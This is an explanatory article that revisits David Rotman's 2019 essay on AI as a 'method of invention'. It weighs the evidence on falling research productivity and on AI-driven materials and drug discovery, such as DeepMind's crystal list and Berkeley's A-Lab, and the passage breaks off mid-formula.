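# David Rotman's 2019 article "AI is reinventing the way we invent"

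## What did the article argue, and how was the AI-driven laboratory meant to work?

David Rotman's *AI is reinventing the way we invent* (2019) is an MIT Technology Review feature about the use of artificial intelligence in scientific research. Rotman argued that AI's largest economic effect might come from helping researchers come up with new ideas, which were getting more expensive to find, rather than from driverless cars or voice assistants. The article is dated February 15, 2019, and also ran in the March/April print issue (MIT Technology Review, 2019).

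Rotman came to the subject from chemistry reporting. According to his staff page, MIT Technology Review's *David Rotman*, he was managing senior editor at the magazine Chemical Week before he moved in January 1998 to cover nanotechnology. The masthead of MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026), the January/February issue, lists him as editor at large, and he says there that he has reported on materials discovery for nearly 40 years. The 2019 article reflects that background. Its examples are batteries, solar cells and drug molecules, and it mostly examines whether AI can get slow fields moving again.

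### From costly ideas to a machine for finding them

Rotman opens the article in the office of Regina Barzilay, an AI researcher at MIT who works within sight of the Novartis research buildings. Chemists at companies like Novartis guess from a compound's structure whether it might make a good medicine, then make and test many variants, most of which fail. Rotman writes that drug and biotech companies kept spending heavily on this work while the number of new drugs based on novel molecules stayed flat for decades.

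Paul Romer had won the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for showing how investment in new ideas drives growth. Rotman asked what would happen if new ideas were running out, and he based his answer on two measures.

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output that the amount of labour and capital in use does not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, gets its growth by subtraction:

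TFP growth = output growth − (capital's weight × capital growth) − (labour's weight × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, with weights of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour. Capital accounts for 1.2 points of the growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves 1.1 points of TFP growth. Economists often treat that remainder as the contribution of innovation, as Rotman did. This is imprecise, because the Bureau also counts economies of scale, better management and the reallocation of resources as sources of TFP growth, so slow TFP growth over a decade doesn't necessarily mean that innovation was weak.

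Research productivity is the output of new ideas, measured as a growth rate, divided by the number of researchers. If chips improve at a steady pace while the number of people improving them rises, research productivity falls. Rotman described it as the number of researchers needed for a given result, which is the inverse and rises as research productivity falls. He relied here on an early version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who calculate that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

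The rest of the argument depends heavily on why ideas cost more. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks the great inventions, such as electric power and the combustion engine, have already been made. If he is right, a better search tool has little left to find. Rotman preferred the explanation of Gordon's colleague Ben Jones, who describes a "burden of knowledge": science has grown so large that researchers need longer to master it, specialise more narrowly and have to work in bigger, more expensive teams. On this view, there are still discoveries to make, and a machine might help by overcoming the limit on how much people can take in.

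Businesses made things worse by retreating from basic research. AT&T's Bell Labs and Xerox's PARC had once produced the transistor, the solar cell and the laser printer, but most large companies in rich countries had since abandoned such work, and US federal research spending had been flat, particularly outside the life sciences. New materials suffered most because they take 15 to 20 years to develop, while venture capitalists generally want their money back within seven. As a result, the world still relied on lithium-ion batteries from the early 1990s and silicon solar cells designed decades earlier. Both were getting cheaper, but Rotman attributed this largely to manufacturing and scale.

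Machine learning programs find patterns in examples, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. Rotman had in mind deep learning, a kind of machine learning that uses neural networks. These networks have many layers of simple numerical units, and the connections between the units change during training. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and his coauthors showed that such a network, trained on a huge number of pictures, could identify a leopard or a dalmatian. Rotman reasoned that a network able to search millions of images for a spotted dog could perhaps also search millions of molecules for one with a useful property.

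Rotman put the number of potentially drug-like molecules at up to 10⁶⁰, more than the number of atoms in the solar system. *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules* (Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues, 2016) cites estimates from 10²³ to 10⁶⁰, so his figure is the top of a very wide range. Even the lowest estimate is far larger than the number of substances chemists have ever made, about 10⁸, so he was still right that there are a great many molecules to sort through.

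Rotman argues that if much of innovation consists of making predictions from data, and machine learning makes predictions cheaply, then AI might be a "method of invention". Cockburn, Henderson and Stern use this term in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* for a technique that makes other inventions easier to produce. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, the chemist at the centre of the article, went furthest, telling Rotman that the growth from AI in research might far exceed the effect of all the AIs that drive cars, improve diagnoses and help people shop.

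### The AlphaGo comparison

Rotman cited AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, as evidence that a machine could be inventive. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Professional commentators at first took its now-famous Move 37 in the second game for a mistake, but the move later decided the game. By the same reasoning, deep-learning programs trained on enough experimental data and chemical literature might find compounds that no chemist had considered.

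In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) explains that AlphaGo first learned from human games which moves were plausible, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reinforced the strategies that won. During a match, it looked only at the most promising lines. This is closer to the opposite of Rotman's claim that AlphaGo won by studying the nearly unlimited possible moves.

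Chemistry is hard for reasons other than the number of possible molecules, since Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, vastly more than the highest estimate for drug-like molecules. Correa-Baena, Hippalgaonkar and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Materials Development via Automation, Machine Learning, and High-Performance Computing*, point out that Go has fixed rules and a fixed board, whereas in materials research the data are sparse, the physics is complicated, experimental errors are large, and some of the conditions that affect the result can't be controlled. One could add that a computer can play and score a game of Go by itself at almost no cost, but somebody has to make a molecule before anyone can find out for certain what it does. The laboratory that Aspuru-Guzik was planning is an attempt to get round this last difficulty by having a robot make and test the molecules.

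### Inside the AI-driven laboratory

Aspuru-Guzik left a tenured chair at Harvard for the University of Toronto in 2018, mainly because he disliked President Trump's policies. When Rotman visited in January 2019, the $1.2 million robot at the centre of the new laboratory was still on a ship from Switzerland, so the article describes how the laboratory was meant to work.

*The Magic Lab* (Rinaldi, 2025) describes how Aspuru-Guzik, who had no suitable room at Harvard for mixing chemicals, built a toy version of the laboratory that mixed cocktails. The machine had pumps, cups of tequila and juice, a cup of vinegar as a control, and no recipes. Students ordered drinks by email and scored them from zero for perfect to four for terrible. The first drinks were random and awful (one was pure vinegar), but each score improved the machine's estimate of which proportions people would like, and within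 a couple of hundred orders it could make a good margarita. The full laboratory was to apply the same cycle of guessing, making, measuring and guessing again to molecules.

The cycle starts when a generative model, a machine-learning system that learns from examples and produces new ones, proposes a molecule. Rotman names two kinds: the generative adversarial network, in which one network fabricates examples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and the autoencoder, which Aspuru-Guzik's group had already adapted to chemistry.

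Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues began with SMILES, a standard way of writing a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). Their autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder converts the text into a fixed-length list of numbers, 196 for drug-like molecules, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the text from those numbers alone. Training on 250,000 commercially available compounds favored encodings that kept the features most important for rebuilding a molecule.

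The 196 numbers are also coordinates, so every molecule has a position in a space where its neighbours tend to resemble it. Points close to ibuprofen decode into molecules much like ibuprofen, and the resemblance fades with distance. To make the space suitable for searching, the researchers added random noise to the encoder's output, so that the decoder had to work for points around each known molecule as well as for the exact point. They also trained a third network to predict a molecule's properties from its coordinates, which arranged the space so that molecules with high values of a property lie in one region and those with low values in another.

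A program can now improve a molecule gradually, which is hard to do by editing SMILES text because changing one character may produce gibberish. The program can always move a point slightly towards higher predicted values, and the decoder then turns the new point back into a molecule. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues tested this on molecules from the bottom tenth of a scale that combined drug-likeness with ease of synthesis. Their search consistently reached better scores than random search or a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines molecules by hand-written rules.

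A computer calculated these scores, though, and the output needed heavy filtering. Depending on conditions, between less than 1% and 70% of the new texts described a valid molecule. Some of the valid molecules contained chemical groups that are unstable or difficult to make.

After a molecule is designed on a computer, chemists still have to work out how to make it. They do this through retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from the molecule, through simpler and simpler pieces, to ingredients a laboratory can obtain. Rotman says this can take weeks to months, and Aspuru-Guzik wanted software to do it.

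**Making and measuring.** The robot then synthesizes the compound and passes it to instruments such as a mass spectrometer, which helps identify a substance from the masses of its molecules and their fragments. These instruments produce data faster than people can interpret it, so the laboratory also uses machine learning at this stage to work out the material's properties. Measurement had already become much faster. Correa-Baena and colleagues note that one kind of high-resolution X-ray measurement could take a whole day with 1970s equipment but took less than an hour by 2018. For some properties, statistical inference from a quick test of a finished device was at least ten times faster than the traditional instruments.

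**Choosing the next experiment.** The results go back to the software, which adjusts the structure and picks what to make next. Aspuru-Guzik calls this "closing the loop." Failed experiments are useful too, because the model can use them to narrow its search. Correa-Baena and colleagues complain that data on failures are hard to find, and a machine that logs every run would collect them automatically.

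Aspuru-Guzik insisted on automating the whole cycle because proposing materials faster would achieve little by itself. Computers could already predict new materials far faster than anyone could make and check them, as Correa-Baena and colleagues point out, so more proposals would only have added to the backlog of untested materials.

### Forecasts with numbers attached

Once the robot was running, Aspuru-Guzik expected to make about 48 novel materials every two days. Rotman described this as one promising new material every hour, which assumes that the robot runs day and night. "Promising" is also generous, because the figure counts every compound made, whether or not it is any good. Still, close to 8,800 compounds a year would have been an extraordinary rate for one laboratory. It is slow compared with AlphaGo, since a hundred thousand trials would take more than eleven years.

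Tonio Buonassisi, an MIT mechanical engineer and a coauthor of the 2018 paper on accelerating materials development, wanted to develop new materials in two to five years instead of 15 to 20. He spoke of a tenfold acceleration, though going from 15 years to five is only threefold. In that paper, Correa-Baena and colleagues observe that the leaders of funding bodies stay in their posts for two to five years and expect results within that time, and that students and postdoctoral researchers stay in a laboratory for about as long. The target seems to be based more on how long people will wait than on any estimate of what a laboratory can do. Correa-Baena and colleagues expected the new tools to transform materials research over the coming decade, which means by about 2028.

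Aspuru-Guzik also hoped to build a molecular printer for $30,000, cheap enough to open chemistry to almost anyone. His group, Matter Lab, has since stated a wider aim of developing a material in one year for $1 million, compared with a typical ten years and more than $10 million. It gives these figures on its page *Self-driving lab*, a term now commonly used for an AI-driven laboratory.

Rotman also picked out three startups, but made no predictions about them. Atomwise used neural networks to search large databases for small molecules that bind to chosen proteins. Kebotix combined robots with AI to develop new materials and chemicals. Deep Genomics was looking for oligonucleotides, short strands of genetic material, to treat genetic diseases.

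### The doubts in the article

Angel Guzman-Perez, a drug researcher at Amgen, was working with Barzilay and had good reason to hope the method would succeed, but he was cautious. He said many of his fellow medicinal chemists were sceptical because they had heard similar promises before, about computational design, combinatorial chemistry (the rapid production of large families of related compounds) and high-throughput screening (which tests such compounds in bulk). Each turned out to be somewhat helpful, but none would "magically get you a new drug". The last two are uncomfortable precedents for a laboratory whose selling point is the number of compounds it can make and test. This time, software was supposed to learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, but Guzman-Perez thought it too early to tell whether that would be enough. He was encouraged by how quickly AI had transformed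 image recognition, though that progress doesn't show that AI can do the same for drug discovery.

John Van Reenen, one of the economists behind the work on falling research productivity, told Rotman that countries could keep productivity growing if they were willing to spend more on research, and that tax incentives would help. He did not think they had to wait for a new technology.

Rotman conceded that chemistry and materials science had not yet had their AlphaGo moment, when an algorithm outdoes the most accomplished human at coming up with a new drug or material. He named no drug or material that machine learning had discovered. He wrote that the programs "could soon prove themselves in the lab", although the article's headline described the reinvention as already under way.

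## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Rotman took the claim that ideas were getting more expensive from four economists: Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Bloom and colleagues write growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. The argument is about what goes into it.

The four economists measure the flow of new ideas indirectly, as the percentage growth in something research is supposed to improve, such as chip density or corn yield. By this definition, an idea is whatever raises that measure by a fixed percentage, on average.

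They divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers to get the effective number of researchers, rather than counting people. In *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, Matt Clancy of the Institute for Progress gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million when a scientist earns $20,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers, and it still has 1,000 if it spends $80 million when a scientist earns $80,000. The measure includes spending on equipment, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers if they earn less.

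Many growth models, including Paul Romer's from 1990, assume that research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant rate forever. Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption.

### What the measurements found

They found falling research productivity almost everywhere. These are some of the results from the 2017 working paper:

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve | β |
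|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| New drug molecules | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | – |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 21 | 3.7 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | rising | −0.9 |
| Listed companies, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

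If research productivity falls continuously by 5.3% a year, after t years it is at e^(−0.053t) of its starting level, and it halves when t = ln 2 / 0.053, or about 13 years. Growth is the product of research productivity and research effort, so the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, which means it doubled about every 16 years. Research productivity fell 41-fold over the same period. Because the rise in effort didn't fully offset this fall, TFP growth dropped by a little less than half.

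Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35% a year. The pace held for more than four decades while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Rotman used that figure, but Bloom and colleagues had put the increase at more than 75-fold in a January 2017 draft. The draft left out the chip research of large firms such as IBM and AT&T, and they conceded in its notes that this might overstate the growth "slightly". By September they had added these firms, using patent records to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned semiconductors. This made the 1971 starting point much larger and reduced the increase to 18-fold. Other reasonable ways of adding up the spending also show an increase, ranging from 8-fold to 26-fold.

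Research productivity for crops fell by roughly 5% a year on average, though the rate varied widely. Cotton is the exception when research on pesticides and herbicides is counted along with research on seeds. By that measure, research effort rose only 1.7-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yield growth increased by a larger factor. Research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then declined. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than eight to just over one.

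For companies, the economists used growth in sales, staff or market value as a stand-in for ideas. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of their sample. This is their weakest evidence, since a company's sales can grow or shrink for many reasons unrelated to research.

The national figure doesn't depend much on the details of the calculation. Doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of ideas, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Allowing for this changes the yearly fall from 5.3% to 4.1%. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), the economists divided research spending by GDP per person instead of by wages and got 4.4%.

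### Why chips have a low β and the economy a high one

It may seem odd that research productivity fell faster in chips, the great success of the age, than in the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues explain this with a model in which research gets harder as technology advances:

TFP growth = αA^(−β) × S

Here A is the level of technology, S is the effective number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets how productive research is at the start. Research productivity is the term αA^(−β). If β is zero, productivity never changes. The higher β is, the more each advance reduces it.

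To find β, take logarithms of research productivity and look at how they change over time. The constant drops out, which leaves:

yearly fall in research productivity = β × yearly growth of A

For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the economy, research productivity fell by 5.3% a year while TFP grew by only about 1.5%, so β is 3.4. Doubling the density of a chip lowers research productivity by about 13%, whereas doubling the economy's TFP would lower it by about 90%. Companies kept adding researchers to meet the demand for better chips, which raised density so much that chip research became far less productive.

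A doubling of transistors may not be comparable to a doubling of TFP. The economists partly address this in the online appendix, where they measure the semiconductor industry by its own TFP and still find a β of only 0.3.

The same equation gives the long-run growth rate. For growth to stay constant, S must rise exactly as fast as research productivity falls, and the rate of that fall is β times growth. Rearranged:

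long-run growth = growth of researchers / β

With research effort rising at 4.3% a year and a β of 3.4, this gives about 1.3%, close to the actual US average. In this model, research spending has to keep rising to sustain productivity growth, because a single permanent increase speeds up growth only for a time. Van Reenen's advice to Rotman, that countries could sustain productivity growth by spending more on research, leaves out this condition. If the number of researchers stopped growing, TFP growth would slowly fade towards zero.

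### Exhausted inventions or too much to learn

The equation describes a decline without explaining it. The decline would follow from Robert Gordon's view that the great inventions are behind us, but also from Ben Jones's burden of knowledge. (Ben Jones is not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom.) Bloom and colleagues report that Gordon regards the strong US productivity growth of 1996 to 2004 as a temporary blip and expects growth at best to return to the slower rates of 1973 to 1996. Ben Jones's evidence is that, over time, inventors have become older at their first patent and their teams have grown, as his account predicts.

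Neither account fits the cancer figures neatly. If the field were only running out of ideas, or accumulating more for researchers to learn, its research should not have first become more productive for a decade. New methods can evidently make progress easier for a time before it gets harder again.

Bloom and colleagues also mention two possible causes unrelated to the supply of ideas. Established firms may be spending more on research that protects their market position, and cuts in basic research may have hurt the work that depends on it. The second resembles Rotman's complaint about the decline of corporate laboratories. If either is right, better policy could reverse part of the fall in research productivity.

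### Ideas, or exponential growth?

A more basic objection is that much of the result follows from defining progress as percentage growth. Clancy illustrates this with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields grew from about 100 bushels to about 150, that annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1%. By Bloom's measure, ideas got harder to find, even though the same amount of research was still adding as many bushels each year.

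The economists concede this, calling their definition of an idea a convenient one and writing that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose percentages because living standards grow that way, and theirs is the right question for an article about economic growth. But the claim that exponential growth is getting harder is narrower than the one Rotman passed on, since a slower percentage gain in corn yields doesn't mean that new ideas are running out.

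The gains could instead come from entirely new kinds of technology, as when cars replaced horses. The national figures should include these gains, since TFP should reflect new industries as well as better versions of old ones. Those figures do show a fall, but Clancy cites work that attributes part of the slowdown in US TFP growth since 2000 to rising spending on services and to workers moving house less often.

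### The evidence from patents

The most direct challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They object that Bloom and colleagues infer a shortage of ideas from slow growth, when the problem might lie in how ideas turn into growth. They point out that even Ben Jones did not use data to connect inventors' age and team size to national output. They therefore examine separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

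Fort and colleagues matched US patents to Census Bureau records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the 2010s. Among companies listed on the stock market, the ratio ended lower than it began. This difference matters for the company results in Bloom's 2017 working paper, which come only from listed firms, though the version published in 2020 also uses Census data. The share of US patents that Fort and colleagues could match to listed firms fell from 63% to 55%.

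They also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% obtained about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s it obtained about 4.7% more. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, by 1.2 points at the start of the period and 3.7 points at the end. The first version of the paper, from April 2025, had already reported that researchers were producing more patents.

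Patents may not measure ideas well, because firms keep some inventions secret and many patents are worth very little. Fort and colleagues tried to correct for quality by counting citations from other firms and by counting "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both rose relative to research spending, although breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet and then fell considerably. However, after they accounted for each firm's research spending, the average number of patents granted declined over time. This was one of only two clear declines in 18 such tests, but it came from the simplest test.

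Even if every patent were a good idea, the two findings could both be true. Multiplying the growth equation by A gives αA^(1−β) new ideas per researcher. For any β between 0 and 1, this number rises as technology advances, while the percentage gain per researcher falls. A scientist could produce more patents than a predecessor did in 1977 and still add a smaller fraction to a much larger stock. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents each year do not guarantee a faster growth rate of patents. They report that the total stock did grow faster over the period. But research spending roughly tripled, so the growth rate would also have had to roughly triple for research productivity, in Bloom's sense, to hold steady.

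The patent records do call the β of 3.4 into question. At that value, each researcher should be producing far fewer ideas than before, in number as well as in percentage terms, but the records show no such decline. Either patents are a poor way to count ideas, or much of the national slowdown has causes outside research.

Fort and colleagues favour the second reading. They found that firms' sales grew more slowly in the later years even after accounting for patents, employment, size and age, which suggests that something was slowing all of them. They suspect that ideas spread less easily between firms. An essay in Asterisk magazine puts more of the blame on markets, citing research in which less productive US firms gained market share from more productive ones. Neither explanation is settled. If they are right, faster discovery would solve only part of Rotman's problem, because an invention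 such as a better battery adds to growth only once somebody sells it.

### Higher returns that don't last

Companies also seem to be getting higher returns on their research, at least in manufacturing. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used Census data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. In the first part of that period, a 10% increase in research spending was associated with about 0.1% higher total factor productivity (TFP) the following year. After 2008 the figure was about 0.19%. They also estimated that the yearly revenue a firm gained from an extra dollar of accumulated research rose from 8.8 cents to 23.5 cents, on the common assumption that such knowledge loses 15% of its value each year.

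They also argue from common sense that if research productivity in companies were really falling by 8% to 10% a year, managers ought to have noticed and cut back, yet they kept spending more. This is less convincing than it sounds, because the market for chips was growing so quickly that chip makers had good reason to keep spending while research productivity collapsed.

Returns of 23.5 cents didn't attract enough extra research to bring them down again. Ando and colleagues ruled out more expensive research, higher interest rates and several other causes, and concluded that innovations must now become obsolete sooner. A firm invents something profitable, and then a rival's research makes it worthless. Research could then be very profitable for each firm without helping the economy as much, since part of one company's gain is another's loss. Their result therefore conflicts less with Bloom's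 than their subtitle, "Ideas are not getting harder to find", implies. It also covers a shrinking part of American invention, since manufacturers' share of US patents fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to about 30% in the 2010s, according to Fort and colleagues.

### Were new drug numbers really flat?

Drugs offer a check that doesn't depend on patents, because the US Food and Drug Administration has to approve each one. Jack Scannell of the University of Edinburgh reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010 and have roughly doubled since. Rotman called the numbers flat, which was fair for the decades before 2010 but out of date by 2019. Bloom and colleagues had themselves noted that 2014 and 2015 were among the best years on record.

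The recovery is smaller than it looks from the number of new drugs. Many of the newer ones treat rare diseases, so fewer patients could take each one.

The decline is clearest in cost. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. Scannell and his coauthors named this Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law. Bloom's estimate of the decline, 3.5% a year, is smaller partly because it starts in 1970, includes the recovery and divides spending by wages instead of prices.

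Scannell puts much of the decline down to old successes, and doesn't think chemists are running out of molecules or biological targets. When a patent expires, the drug becomes cheap and works as well as ever, so a new drug has to improve on it to be worth buying. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. Competition from generics pushes companies towards diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which animal and laboratory tests are bad at predicting what will help a patient. Proposing a treatment is easy enough, but finding out whether it works takes expensive human trials, most of which fail. Over the same 60 years, several tools for finding drug candidates, including high-throughput screening and DNA sequencing, became enormously cheaper or faster, yet the cost of a new drug kept rising.

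## Has AI sped up the discovery of materials and drugs?

AI has made it much faster to propose new materials, and robots can now make some of them without a chemist present. But in December 2025, Rotman concluded in MIT Technology Review that materials science still lacked the convincing big win he had hoped for. Researchers have since used AI to find several new superconductors, but these are too modest to change his conclusion. In drug discovery, AI has helped find good candidates, and at least one is now in a late-stage trial.

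### DeepMind's list of stable crystals

The biggest attempt to predict new materials came from Google DeepMind in November 2023. Starting from a catalogue of 48,000 known crystals, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues reported 2.2 million new crystal structures in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023) and judged 381,000 of them stable.

A crystal is "stable" in the narrow sense used here if no mixture of other known compounds, with the same elements in the same proportions, has a lower energy. Otherwise it would tend to break down into that mixture. The result therefore depends on which compounds are already known. All 2.2 million structures were stable when compared with the compounds in earlier databases, but most were no longer stable once the other new structures were included. Future discoveries could rule out some of the remaining 381,000 as well.

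DeepMind's program, GNoME, worked in a loop much like the one Aspuru-Guzik had planned, except that a computer did the testing. It generated more than a billion candidates by modifying known crystals, and a neural network estimated their energies. The researchers then checked the most promising ones with density functional theory, a slower calculation based on the physics of electrons, and used the results to retrain the network. After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures the network picked passed this check, up from less than 6% at the start.

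This supports Rotman's claim that machine learning makes predictions easy to produce, but it doesn't show whether anyone can make the crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, which is encouraging, but those laboratories weren't working through the list, so the number doesn't give a success rate.

To check how many of the crystals were new, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, drew ten entries at random and found that each matched a known crystal structure. The sample is small, but if fewer than about 74% of all the entries had such a match, the chance of getting ten out of ten would be below 5%.

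The main cause is that the calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero and gives every atom a fixed place, even when two elements are similar enough to swap places. One GNoME entry has terbium and samarium in separate positions, although the two have the same charge and are nearly the same size. In a hot furnace they would almost certainly mix at random, and the supposedly new crystal would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound.

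Separating similar atoms also makes a crystal less symmetrical, so Cheetham and Seshadri could check the whole list for the problem. This gave stronger evidence than the ten random entries. The four most common symmetry types on the list all lack a centre of symmetry, and they cover about a third of the entries. In the main database of known inorganic crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it covers 1% of the entries.

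Some of the other predictions would be useless even if correct. About 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in tiny amounts. A ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,500 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which are also radioactive. Together, these entries make up about 11% of the list.

Cheetham and Seshadri still saw some value in the method. They found the proposed combinations of elements credible and expected some of the 381,000 to be strikingly new, though they had not yet found any that were. They also objected to the word "material", which chemists normally reserve for a compound with a demonstrated use. By that standard, DeepMind had published a list of proposed compounds, which would have to be made and tested before any could be used in the batteries and solar cells Rotman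 wrote about.

### What Berkeley's robots made

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, is close to the AI-driven laboratory that Rotman described, but it works with inorganic powders instead of organic molecules. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways of making each target material. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces and ground up the product. An instrument then measured how the product scattered X-rays, and another program used the pattern to identify the crystals in it. If the target made up less than half of the product, the software chose different ingredients and the lab tried again.

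The original paper reported 41 new materials from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with their atoms mixed at random, the same problem Cheetham and Seshadri found in DeepMind's list. In other cases, known compounds explained the X-ray pattern better than the target did. The A-Lab's software checked for evidence that the target had been made but didn't do enough to rule out more ordinary explanations.

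Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, defended it. According to Chemistry World, he published extra data to support the results and conceded that a person could analyse the samples better. He wrote that he had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) say they had meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data and reclassified four others as inconclusive, leaving 36 successes from 57 targets. In the original paper's title, "inorganic materials" has replaced "novel materials".

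In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues drop the claim that the compounds were new but still maintain that the robots made the intended ones. They redid the analysis by hand and found that the 36 X-ray patterns made sense only if the target was present. They also count a synthesis as successful if it produces a partly disordered version of the target. So for many of the compounds, the two sides may disagree only about what to call the material in the crucible.

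The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day, close to the 24 a day that Aspuru-Guzik had forecast for his own laboratory. But only 30% of the recipes produced their target, and the A-Lab made about two different target compounds a day, so his forecast was far too high for the number of new materials.

Learning from failure also contributed less than the 2019 article might suggest. The software found 30 of the 36 compounds with its first set of recipes, modelled on the published literature. Only the other six depended on "closing the loop", the step that Aspuru-Guzik considered essential.

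Eleven of the 17 targets that the A-Lab couldn't make involved reactions that were too slow under its conditions, a problem that had little to do with prediction. The researchers ground up some of the failed samples by hand, heated them to a higher temperature and obtained two more targets. An experienced chemist would have thought of this, but the robots had no instructions for it. A target's calculated stability also didn't clearly predict whether the lab could make it, at least among targets that were all stable or nearly so. This matters for DeepMind's list because stability was the property that GNoME selected for.

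### Superconductors and solar cells

The clearest successes of 2026 are superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. In *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (2026), a team led by Aalto University used machine learning to narrow down a huge number of combinations of elements, then ran detailed quantum calculations on the best candidates and chose two. A group at Rice University made both and confirmed that they superconduct. The Chinese newspaper 科技日报 reports in *机器学习筛选出两种新型超导材料* (2026) that scientists have found more than 7,000 superconductors over the decades but predicted only 20 of them from theory. Two confirmed predictions from one project is a good result by comparison.

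A Chinese group has gone further with an AI agent called ElementsClaw, which can also read papers and plan experiments. 赵 (2026) reports in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* that the agent screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of graphics processor time and picked out 68,000 possible superconductors. The researchers have made four and confirmed that they superconduct. One was in an existing database, where nobody had noticed it, and another had been listed with the wrong structure. The agent designed a third from scratch and worked out the fourth from a similar compound.

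The best of the four works only below 6.5 kelvin (about −267°C). That is too cold for liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin and is much cheaper than liquid helium. The one designed from scratch combines hafnium and zirconium with rhenium. Cheetham and Seshadri single out hafnium and zirconium as having virtually identical chemistry, so their doubts about novelty would apply here too. Even so, people have made and tested these machine-proposed compounds, which is more than Rotman could report in 2019.

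AI-driven laboratories have also been good at improving materials that chemists already know how to make. The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes a robotic system that adjusted ten settings in the preparation of perovskite solar cells and reached efficiencies above 23%. Perovskites are a family of crystals that may become an alternative to silicon. Another system from the same group can make and measure about 216 thin-film devices in a working day. This is closer to what Tonio Buonassisi wanted, since much of the delay in solar research comes from adjusting a promising material until it works well. But improving a known type of material isn't the AlphaGo moment that Rotman was waiting for.

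Aspuru-Guzik's group has been more restrained than he was in 2019. *Spiers Memorial Lecture* (Cheng, Ser and colleagues, September 2024) says that machine learning in chemistry and materials science is having a great impact but is "still not reaching its full potential or maturity".

### Why faster design can't deliver a tenfold gain

Buonassisi had spoken of a tenfold acceleration. How much of this AI can deliver depends mostly on the work it leaves alone. If a share u of the original time stays as slow as before, and the rest becomes s times faster, then:

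overall speed-up = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/s)

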